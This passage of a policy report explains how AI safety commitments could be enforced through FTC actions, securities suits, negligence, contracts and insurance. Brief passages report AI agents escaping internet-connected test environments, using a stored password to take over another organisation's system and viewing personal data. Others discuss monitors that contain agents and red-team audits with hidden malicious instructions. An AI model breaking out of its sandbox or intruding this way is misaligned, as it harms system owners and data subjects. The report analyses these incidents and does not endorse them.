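| Deceptive practices | The FTC, or state attorneys general under similar state laws | The promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | An order against Norwell; under many state laws, penalties too |
| Securities law | Shareholders or the SEC | Norwell misled investors about something important; in many cases, also that it did so knowingly or recklessly | Damages for shareholders; fines for the SEC |
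| Negligence | Someone whom the model harmed | Norwell was careless, and this caused the harm | Compensation |
| Contract | A customer whose agreement contains the promise | Norwell released the model without the test | Whatever the agreement provides, or compensation for the customer's loss |

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, a day after the White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The inquiry concerns possible "unfair or deceptive acts" by AI companies and potential harms to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

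In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information similar to subpoenas. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), each is about 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name them.

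Investigators who have both incident records and marketing material can compare what a company told its customers with what it did. The FTC could also bring a case even if the company broke no promise. A practice is "unfair" if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits, so careless security might qualify by itself.

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed the FTC demand it had received. The FTC wants material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, Curi reports.

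The FTC had demanded information from both companies but had announced no case against either by early December. Chris Mufarrige, who runs its consumer protection work, told senators that month, in response to questions about Google's AI in schools, that he couldn't discuss non-public investigations, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. President Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and only two of its five seats are filled, both by Republicans, so whether it ever enforces a safety promise depends on the priorities of very few people. One of them, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force that seems more interested in American leadership than in regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

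State attorneys general can act without waiting for the FTC. Eight sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, Engadget reports. They allege that the company misled users, including minors, about its chatbot's safety, according to Under30CEO's *FTC Investigation Targets OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

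Norwell's sentence is clearly a representation because it makes a specific claim on a public website. A pledge to a government is less clearly one, since consumers aren't its main audience. But a company weakens that argument if it uses the pledge to reassure the public, as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did with the White House accord.

A reasonable reader would take "will test every frontier model" to mean that an outsider has tested the model now on sale, so the website misleads new subscribers from June onward. If Norwell had promised only to "seek appropriate external testing", the website might not have misled anyone after the same release. Clearly withdrawing the promise before the release would probably also have protected Norwell against complaints from later customers.

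Materiality is harder to prove. The FTC presumes express claims are material, but a company can try to rebut this. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets may not care whether anyone tested it for help with biological weapons, because the danger falls mostly on other people. In a poll that CBS News cites in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. This suggests people care about the subject, but not that they would cancel a subscription over a missing test. A bank that asks about outside testing before it buys a model would be better evidence of materiality.

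The FTC has long experience with broken privacy promises, and its case against Facebook shows that penalties can take years. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking such promises and settled for an order governing the company's future conduct. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty only in 2019, for violating that order.

Norwell would probably also get an order before any fine. The Pulse of NH notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless it has also broken a specific rule. The maximum under the impersonation rule, for example, is $53,088 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026), and the same maximum applies to breaches of FTC orders. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's usual way of winning refunds in federal court.

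State laws can fill some of this gap. In October, the FTC and 20 states sued the retailer Dollar General, alleging that it charged more at the checkout than the price on the shelf. Crowell & Moring note that the states are seeking restitution and penalties under their own laws. A lawsuit over a broken AI safety promise might also need to rely on state law, and it would be harder to prove than a pricing case, where anyone can compare a receipt with a price label.

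### What investors can sue over

Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, was misleading when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 also covers statements made elsewhere, such as in blog posts and speeches, but it requires investors to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss.

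Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Rule 10b-5 already covered its private investors, but the listing adds several things:

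- Buyers in the offering can use section 11.
- The company has to file regular public reports, which give investors more statements to check.
- Investors can usually rely on a presumption that the market price reflects the company's public statements, so each one doesn't have to prove that they read the misleading one.
- A fall in the share price helps to measure the loss.

Damages under section 11 can be much larger than SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose Norwell sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic's figures), and the price had fallen to $70 when investors sued, entirely because the prospectus had misled them. A buyer in the offering could claim $13 a share, and so could someone who paid $111.50 on the first day, because section 11 damages exclude anything paid above the offer price. If every share qualified, the total would be about $12.7 billion.

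Norwell's April promise was about the future, though, and breaking it in June doesn't show that it was false in April. Investors would need evidence that Norwell already planned to skip the test or knew it had no time for one. They would have a stronger case under Rule 10b-5 if Norwell had announced in July that outsiders had tested all its models, because that statement would have been false when Norwell made it.

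On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their decisions to hold back models that didn't meet safety standards, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). A court can test such claims about past conduct against the companies' records.

Courts call vague optimism "puffery", and it usually creates no liability because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's code of ethics, because the court considered the code aspirational. Anthropic uses similarly general language on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where it describes its structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility.

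General statements about safety can still support a lawsuit, depending on the context. The coal company Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and published its accident rates. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders sued. A federal judge let the suit proceed, and it later settled for $265 million.

Dario Amodei made a firmer promise on the day Anthropic listed. He said the company would pace its work on AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise has no date or test, and it depends on the company's own confidence. An investor suing over this would have to show that Anthropic released a model without that confidence, or that Amodei made the statement misleading by leaving out facts. Internal emails might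 show either, but outsiders would find it hard to obtain them.

Anthropic's prospectus is more cautious. It has 93 pages of risks, including that new models may develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If so, that may be legally prudent, because investors can't easily claim that the company misled them about sacrifices it never promised. But warnings don't protect a company that presents a past event as a possibility. If Norwell warned in July that it "may not always have time" for outside tests, it would be hiding that it had already skipped one.

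Anthropic's shareholders have one more option because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock (about 24,100 shares at $83 each) in a listed company of this kind can sue if it fails to do this. But the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it, so a lawsuit over a decision to skip one test would probably fail.

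### Negligence and industry custom

Someone harmed by Norwell's model could sue for negligence. They would have to show that Norwell owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take the care expected of a reasonable company, and that this failure injured them or damaged their property. Evidence of what other companies do, or have promised to do, can help a court decide what is reasonable.

The classic American decision on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing barges that sank in a gale. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners responsible. He reasoned that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse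 their omission".

Following common practice is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. If every leading developer has outsiders test its models and Norwell doesn't, a jury may well conclude that Norwell was careless. If no developer does, Norwell could still lose, because outside testing is available and cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. A claimant can use both the third layer of the White House accord and the EU code to argue that outside assessment is becoming normal.

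Norwell's own promise is also evidence, but courts generally don't treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard. If they did, a company could be worse off for setting itself stricter rules than the law requires. A separate doctrine requires anyone who takes on a safety task for others to do it with reasonable care, at least if others relied on it or the failure increased the danger. Norwell never started its test, and the law is less settled on whether a promise alone is enough to create this duty.

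Causation may be the biggest obstacle. Suppose the model breaks into a hospital's computers and damages them. If outside assessors would have had a 70% chance of finding the problem, and Norwell would then have had a 60% chance of fixing it or holding back the model, the test would have had a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of preventing the break-in. The hospital would lose, because it normally has to show that prevention was more likely than not. A pledge to test is therefore weaker evidence of causation without a pledge to act on the results.

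Negligence law also does little about near misses. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a suit by a coalition of advocacy groups alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If the groups relied on negligence, they would have to show an injury that had already happened.

Break-ins by AI agents are easier to trace to a developer. In one set of cases, Anthropic and an outside partner mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and four models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Almazora reports that one model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. The owner of that system could point to a clear error and a short chain of events, but might recover little if nothing was lost or damaged.

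Anthropic also told investors that it could face product liability claims, and that it is legally unsettled whether AI systems are products or services. If they are products, an injured person might win by showing that a model was defective, without proving that the developer was careless, and the broken promise would then matter less.

### Writing the promise into a contract

A public pledge is usually not a binding contract, because the company makes it to the world at large and asks for nothing in return. One exception is the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), in which the court made a company pay the £100 it had advertised for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The advertisement also said the company had put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Unlike that advertisement, AI safety pledges do not name a sum or say what someone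 must do to earn it.

American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. A customer who had turned down another model because of Norwell's promise might sue on this basis, but most subscribers have probably never read the promise.

A customer with bargaining power can avoid these problems by putting the promise in its agreement. A useful clause would name the dangers the assessor must test for, define "external", and require Norwell to deliver the assessor's summary before the customer gets the model. It would also give the customer a remedy if Norwell breaks the promise, such as a right to leave and recover prepaid fees. A bank that had paid $12 million for a year and left after six months would get back $6 million. If the clause refers to Norwell's safety framework, it should name the version in force at signing,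 because Norwell can rewrite it at any time.

With such a clause, the bank doesn't need to prove that Norwell meant to deceive anyone or that the model did any damage. But the clause protects only the parties. The bank could waive the test because it wants the new model, and the public might never know.

Government buyers have a stronger remedy in the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe the US government three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. If Norwell falsely certified that an outsider had tested the model, an engineer who knew could file the lawsuit and receive part of the money recovered. This would only help if the government wanted the promise in its contracts. Moran notes that the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed in 2026 over terms for military use, so a government buyer's priorities may differ from a safety campaigner's.

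### Why lawyers may prefer vague promises

The example of Strict and Lax, the two invented developers, showed that SB 53 can penalize a developer for breaking a precise promise when a vaguer one would have avoided the penalty. The same is true of all four legal routes in this section, so a careful lawyer has a reason to make a promise vague before the developer publishes it.

Some wording in the pledges fits this explanation, including the Seoul text's "as appropriate", the Paris Call's "consistent with existing practices" and the "will aim to" in the accord's deadline for board committees. Ambiguity also helped OpenAI defend its release of GPT-5.3-Codex against the Midas Project's complaint.

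However, the pledges were already vague in 2023, when companies promised to "commit generally" to protecting children and no regulator had yet tried to enforce such a pledge. Pledges are also vague because researchers disagree on how to measure many of the dangers, and because rivals who sign a joint text have to find wording they can all accept.

Some promises have also become more precise as the legal risk has grown. The accord's signatories set their firm deadline for hiring an auditor after the FTC had sent its demands and California had sued OpenAI. OpenAI put numbered risk levels in the framework it wrote to match the state laws. It would probably have left those levels out if it had chosen its wording mainly out of fear of enforcement, but the Midas Project's complaint about them may make the next version more cautious.

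Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition and uncertain thresholds as its reasons. The few cases available suggest that legal caution affects individual clauses, but not that enforcement makes safety promises vaguer overall.

A company can also limit its legal risk without making its promises vague. Norwell could have promised that, for every model, it would either have an external assessor test it before release or announce on the day of release that none had. Customers and investors would then know whether each model had been externally tested, and Norwell could have responded to its rival in June without breaking its promise.

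## What insurance AI developers can buy

AI developers can buy insurance that covers some legal claims up to a fixed limit, but these limits are far below the claims developers could face. The German insurer Munich Re, for example, sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, while Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

### What Anthropic told investors

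In the share-sale prospectus it made public in October 2026, Anthropic wrote that its existing insurance might not cover everything it could owe if outsiders misuse its models, if the models themselves cause harm or if customers use them in high-risk settings. A catastrophic incident might require more cover than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could provide. Anthropic added that it might not be able to insure some AI risks on reasonable terms, "or at all". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the main passages.

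The filing also contains firmer evidence than these warnings about what might happen. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed three things: its insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement, it has given uncapped indemnities, and its directors' insurance is getting more expensive.

The settlement ended a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had taken from pirate websites, and it comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Some authors and publishers opted out and sued separately, and music companies and Canadian news publishers have brought their own cases.

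An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A developer might promise to pay if a third party sues a business customer over something the model wrote. If the promise is uncapped, the developer can't know its maximum cost. If one flaw led to a $5 million lawsuit against each of 400 customers, the developer would owe $2 billion, and a $50 million policy would cover 2.5% of it.

Directors' and officers' insurance pays legal costs and damages when shareholders or regulators sue a company's leaders. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested this insurance could help enforce the White House accord. If staff report a safety problem internally under the accord, he argued, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny the directors cover. Directors who might have to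 pay personally would have a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage staff from putting problems in writing, which would weaken the internal reporting that the accord depends on.

### The exclusions in ordinary policies

Most businesses have general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or, in many policies, defame someone. Older policies typically neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and the insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way. According to National Law Review, insurers also covered cyberattacks silently at first, then excluded them and finally sold separate policies for them.

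Insurers are adding AI exclusions, clauses that remove a class of loss from a policy. By late 2025, AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to add them. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that another insurer, Mosaic, said AI was too much of a "black box". The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, then introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that exclusions began taking effect in January 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had also sought them, and state regulators approved more than 80% of those requests.

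By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number of insurers is probably much smaller, since about 48 insurers could reach that total by each filing one exclusion in each of those states.

An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. It says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyberattacks, data loss and professional services, which insurers can also use to refuse AI claims.

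How much cover an exclusion removes depends on its wording. Some exclusions apply only to claims "for" a certain loss, while others apply to any claim "arising out of" AI output. Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist on a route that a chatbot suggested. Under the first wording, the delivery company would probably still have cover, because the claim is for a road accident. Under the second, the insurer could argue that the accident arose out of the chatbot's answer. W.R. Berkley proposed even broader wording that would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

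Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in a letter that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh negotiates for companies that buy insurance, so the letter is partly a bargaining position.

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they can also move losses to developers. A business whose own insurer refuses to pay has more reason to claim under an indemnity from the developer. Bloomberg Law advises companies to use indemnities and other contract terms to shift some of their AI risk.

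### Specialist cover for users and for developers

Frontier developers need cover for the same mistake repeated across thousands of customers and for damage their models do before anyone has bought them, whereas a business that uses AI mostly needs cover for its own mistakes, such as a chatbot that quotes the wrong price.

Specialist policies fit the first need better. Munich Re's $50 million would be ample for many businesses that rely on a chatbot. Testudo, a British insurer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) also specialise in AI risks. Both are start-ups with links to the Lloyd's of London insurance market. AIUC, co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, has its own safety standard, AIUC-1.

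Insurers also sell specialist policies to the major developers. A developer may want one even if the limit is far below its possible losses, because the policy shows regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to bear some of it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That figure may be too high, since Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the newspaper's sources disagreed about it.

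The wording of specialist policies can create further gaps. Bloomberg Law found some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the buyer can't explain. Another form defines AI as a system that works toward "human-defined objectives". Any of these clauses would have given an insurer grounds to dispute a claim when agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, because some of the models were unreleased, nobody could fully explain their behaviour, and no person had asked them to attack the organisations they entered.

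### How large the claims could be

Even a non-catastrophic claim against an AI developer can exceed these limits. Riedenstein reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel company, sued Google for $110 million because an AI-generated search summary falsely stated that a state attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost $24 million in sales.

Copyright claims can be much larger. The authors who sued Anthropic could have sought between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and more if the infringement was wilful. At $30,000 each, 500,000 works would have cost Anthropic $15 billion. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) put possible damages as high as tens of billions of dollars.

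| Amount | What it measures | Who gave the figure | What they sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 million | One claim against Google | Wolf River Electric | Solar panels |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's settlement with authors | Anthropic, in its filing | AI models |
| Tens of billions | What Anthropic might have owed those authors after a trial | Ropes & Gray | Legal advice |
| Tens or even hundreds of billions | Legal liabilities that the biggest AI companies may be building up | Insurers that specialise in AI | AI insurance |

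Large companies often combine policies from several insurers for more coverage, but Anthropic would need 30 policies of $50 million to match its $1.5 billion settlement. OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage would pay for a fifth of it. The settlement is an imperfect test of AI insurance because it concerned how Anthropic had obtained books. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a bigger policy for model errors might have paid nothing.

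The highest estimate comes from companies that earn more when their customers are worried, and it concerns losses that may never occur. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

The evidence of a shortage is better. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". An insurer gains little by telling customers it can't sell them what they want, although the statement might attract investors. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's brokerage arm, also sees too little capacity but thinks this is changing. Anthropic, a buyer, described the same problem in its prospectus.

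Insurers have a good reason to keep limits low: accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. A factory fire usually leads to claims from one factory, but a flaw in a popular model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses in the same week. An insurer that sold each of them a modest policy might owe more than it could pay.

### Paying from the company's own funds

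A developer that can't buy enough insurance can self-insure, which means paying for losses with its own money. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering this in 2025, and Anthropic was already using its own money for part of the copyright settlement. Based on prospectus figures cited by Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That is almost 88 times the cost of the settlement, not counting the proceeds of the November share sale.

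But Anthropic needs much of this money for other things. It has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. A serious incident could also reduce its revenue just when it had to pay damages.

Self-insurance also leaves a developer with too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $200 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion in harm. If that happened, the developer would lose at most $200 billion, and the victims would bear the other $1.8 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million. If it thinks only about money, it won't pay $500 million a year to remove the risk, though everyone else would be much better off if it did.

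### A mutual or compulsory insurance

Several developers could also form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Shipowners and nuclear operators have insured themselves this way for decades. The members of an AI mutual would understand the technology better than most insurers do, and they would have a financial reason to check on each other, since they would all share the cost of one member's accident. The mutual could charge a careless member more or refuse to cover it.

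A mutual works best when it has many members with unrelated risks, but there are few frontier developers, and their models may share weaknesses. If six of them each paid in $2 billion, the $12 billion pool could cover one $10 billion loss but not two in the same year. The members would also have to share details of their incidents with competitors, which would raise the same antitrust questions that the planned industry authority faces. Smaller developers might worry that their largest rivals would set their premiums.

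Lawmakers could instead make insurance compulsory, as it is for drivers in most places. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurers reduce risk because lower risk lets them charge less and win customers, and because preventing accidents saves them money on policies they have already sold. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

The amount of compulsory cover would be hard to set. A frontier developer could easily meet a $50 million requirement, which would hardly affect its behaviour. If the requirement were $5 billion and no insurer would sell that much cover, it could keep developers out of the market altogether, unless the developers formed a mutual to provide it.

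American nuclear law combines several of these ideas. Operators must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each large site, and if an accident costs more, they all contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and the law caps operators' liability at that amount. The country has roughly 90 reactors, and a similar fund for AI would have far fewer contributors, so each developer would have to promise much more to provide as much.

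### The arguments over a government backstop

Some industry officials have called for a government backstop, under which the state would pay part of any loss too large for insurers. The usual American model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers pay the first part of a large terrorism loss and the government pays most of the rest. The government can recover some of what it pays through a surcharge on policyholders. The programme expires in 2027. FDD (2025), a national-security think tank in Washington, wants Congress to use the renewal to add a similar programme for cyberattacks. It argues that this would lower premiums and persuade more companies to buy cover, at almost no cost to taxpayers if the government recovers what it pays.

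Similarly, insurers might sell far more cover for ordinary AI losses if they knew that the government would pay for the very worst ones. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a CSIS paper from September, Allen (2026) makes a broader case for government help. He proposes policy measures to build a robust American market for AI insurance, which he thinks would speed up AI adoption. But adoption depends mainly on cover for businesses that use AI, and a market that served them well could still offer little to a frontier developer.

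The main objection to a government backstop is that it protects developers from the consequences of their own decisions. An office owner can do little to prevent a terrorist attack, but an AI developer chooses how thoroughly to test its models. If the government will pay for the worst outcomes, the developer has less reason to prevent them, and its insurer has less reason to demand precautions.

A surcharge would also be harder to spread. If insurers paid the first $1 billion of an $11 billion loss and 20% of the rest, they would pay $3 billion and the government $8 billion. Millions of policyholders could repay the government without much trouble, but six developers would owe more than $1.3 billion each, including the five that were not at fault.

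Investors could take on some of the risk instead of taxpayers. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes proposals to use catastrophe bonds, which already cover some climate risks. Investors in such a bond earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. They would want to know how likely that disaster is, but there is very little historical data on AI to base an estimate on.

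Liability law affects all of these options, because insurers need to know how much a court could order a developer to pay. At the end of November, Sellers (2026) suggested in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic's position on liability may matter most to insurers. That autumn, the company circulated a draft federal bill that, according to Baker Botts, would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

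On that description, people harmed by a model could still sue for negligence in state courts. This keeps some pressure on developers to be careful, but it gives insurers no upper limit on liability like the one nuclear operators have. Cimino also said the draft doesn't include everything Anthropic wants in law, so the company could still ask for a cap or a backstop later.

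## Whether the commitments can support underwriting

An insurer underwrites a risk by deciding whether to cover it, on what terms and at what price. It will charge a developer less for keeping a safety commitment only if it expects fewer or smaller claims as a result. The shared pledges suggest good questions for underwriters to ask, but few of the promises are precise enough, or checked well enough, to justify a discount by themselves. AIUC-1, a standard that an insurance start-up wrote for AI agents, comes closer to justifying one, but it deals mostly with more ordinary dangers than the pledges do.

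### How a premium is built

A premium starts from the expected loss, which is how often the insurer expects a claim multiplied by the average claim size. The insurer then adds its expenses, such as commissions and staff. Property and casualty insurers, which also sell liability cover, have had average expenses of 27% to 32% of premiums since 2005, according to McKinsey's *How AI will reshape the economics of insurance*. Finally, the insurer adds a charge for uncertainty, because losses vary from year to year and its estimate of the expected loss may be wrong.

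Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, which its insurance policy would cover in full. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If the insurer wants another $0.4 million for uncertainty and spends 30% of the premium on expenses, it has to charge $2 million a year.

The developer then promises to install a monitor that stops agents from leaving their test environments, which would halve the chance of a loss. If the insurer is sure the monitor is running, the expected loss falls from $1 million to $0.5 million. If the insurer thinks the developer is equally likely to keep or break the promise, the expected loss falls only to $0.75 million, the average of those two figures.

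| What the insurer believes | Chance of a claim | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no monitor | 2% | $1 million | $2 million |
| The promise is as likely broken as kept | 1.5% | $0.75 million | $1.64 million |
| The monitor is certainly running | 1% | $0.5 million | $1.29 million |

Convincing the insurer is therefore worth about $357,000 a year to the developer, so an outside audit pays for itself only if it costs less than that.

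The developer in the middle row also has a poor incentive. It pays $1.64 million whether or not it ever installs the monitor, so it gets the discount just for promising to install it. An insurer that understands this may give no discount until someone checks that the monitor is in place.

Even a free policy would save a frontier developer only $2 million a year, so no discount could pay for a safety test that delays a release and costs $20 million. As long as a specialist policy covers only about $50 million, insurance can encourage cheap precautions such as monitoring and better logs, but it can't do much to encourage a pause.

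### Five tests for a usable control

Before giving a discount, an underwriter would want a control to pass five tests:

- **It is specific.** Two underwriters who read the promise should agree on what would break it.
- **Someone other than the developer can check it.** The insurer needs evidence when it sells the policy and again when it investigates a claim.
- **It is linked to losses the policy would pay.** A control can matter a great deal to the public and still have no effect on the price, for example if the policy excludes the harm it prevents.
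- **It differs between applicants.** If every developer has the same control, the insurer may lower its prices in general, but it can't tell who should pay less than the others.
- **It lasts for the policy term.** This is usually a year.

Unlike the public, underwriters can ask a developer for confidential documents before they agree to cover it. They can also write a commitment into the policy, so that a developer that breaks it risks losing its cover.

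A promise can also affect claims by changing who wins in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. That is plausible if a developer does what its documents describe, but if it doesn't, the documents help the claimant. A precise promise might therefore raise the premium of a developer with a poor record of keeping its promises.

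### The pledges as underwriting evidence

None of the three main sets of commitments passes all five tests, and they fail in different places.

| Test | White House accord | Seoul frameworks | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | In part | Depends on the company | Mostly |
| Checkable | Yes, if the insurer sees the auditor's report | Seldom by outsiders | Yes, through documents the regulator also gets |
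| Linked to covered losses | The clause on hacking | Mainly to losses far above policy limits | In part |
| Differs between applicants | The promises don't | Yes, but the differences are hard to compare | The model reports do |
| Lasts for the term | No fixed term | Companies can rewrite them at any time | Backed by law |

The most useful part of the White House accord for an insurer is the outside auditor. The accord lets a company keep the auditor's report private, but an underwriter can ask to see it, along with the targets the controls were supposed to meet. This would reveal whether a company's controls "work as intended" only because it set low targets. The clause against models that hack other systems also addresses break-ins like those of 2026, which could lead to claims for damage. But all six companies made the same promises, so signing doesn't help an insurer choose between them.

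The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul differ far more, but an insurer can't use them to rank the companies because each company measures danger in its own way. The frameworks also concentrate on catastrophes. An insurer whose policy has a $50 million limit pays $50 million whether the harm comes to $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it benefits if catastrophes become rarer but not if they become smaller. The frameworks hardly cover copyright, although the largest known payment by a frontier developer was Anthropic's copyright settlement.

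The commitments can also change during a policy's term. An insurer that had priced a one-year policy in January 2026 based on Anthropic's promise to pause would have lost the basis for that price by the end of February.

The EU code gives an underwriter the most useful information, mainly through its model reports. An insurer could ask a company for the copy it sent to the regulator, and the company would risk a fine if that report misled the regulator. A company can still change its framework but has to record why. The code's incident reports go only to the authorities for now, but if the European Commission found a way to share them, they could eventually provide the loss history that insurers lack.

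### AIUC-1 and its audits

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) designed AIUC-1 with insurance in mind. It applies to AI agents, such as one that answers a shop's customers and issues refunds, and has requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society.

A company that wants a certificate first settles which agent the audit will cover. According to Schellman, which carries out these audits, AIUC's own team then helps the company fix whatever is missing. Next, AIUC attacks the agent to see whether it makes things up, leaks data, uses its tools unsafely or obeys malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. Finally, an outside auditor judges all the evidence against the standard.

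Sensiba, another audit firm, says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a separate audit of the company's policies and operational controls. The auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, the certificate lasts 12 months only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months.

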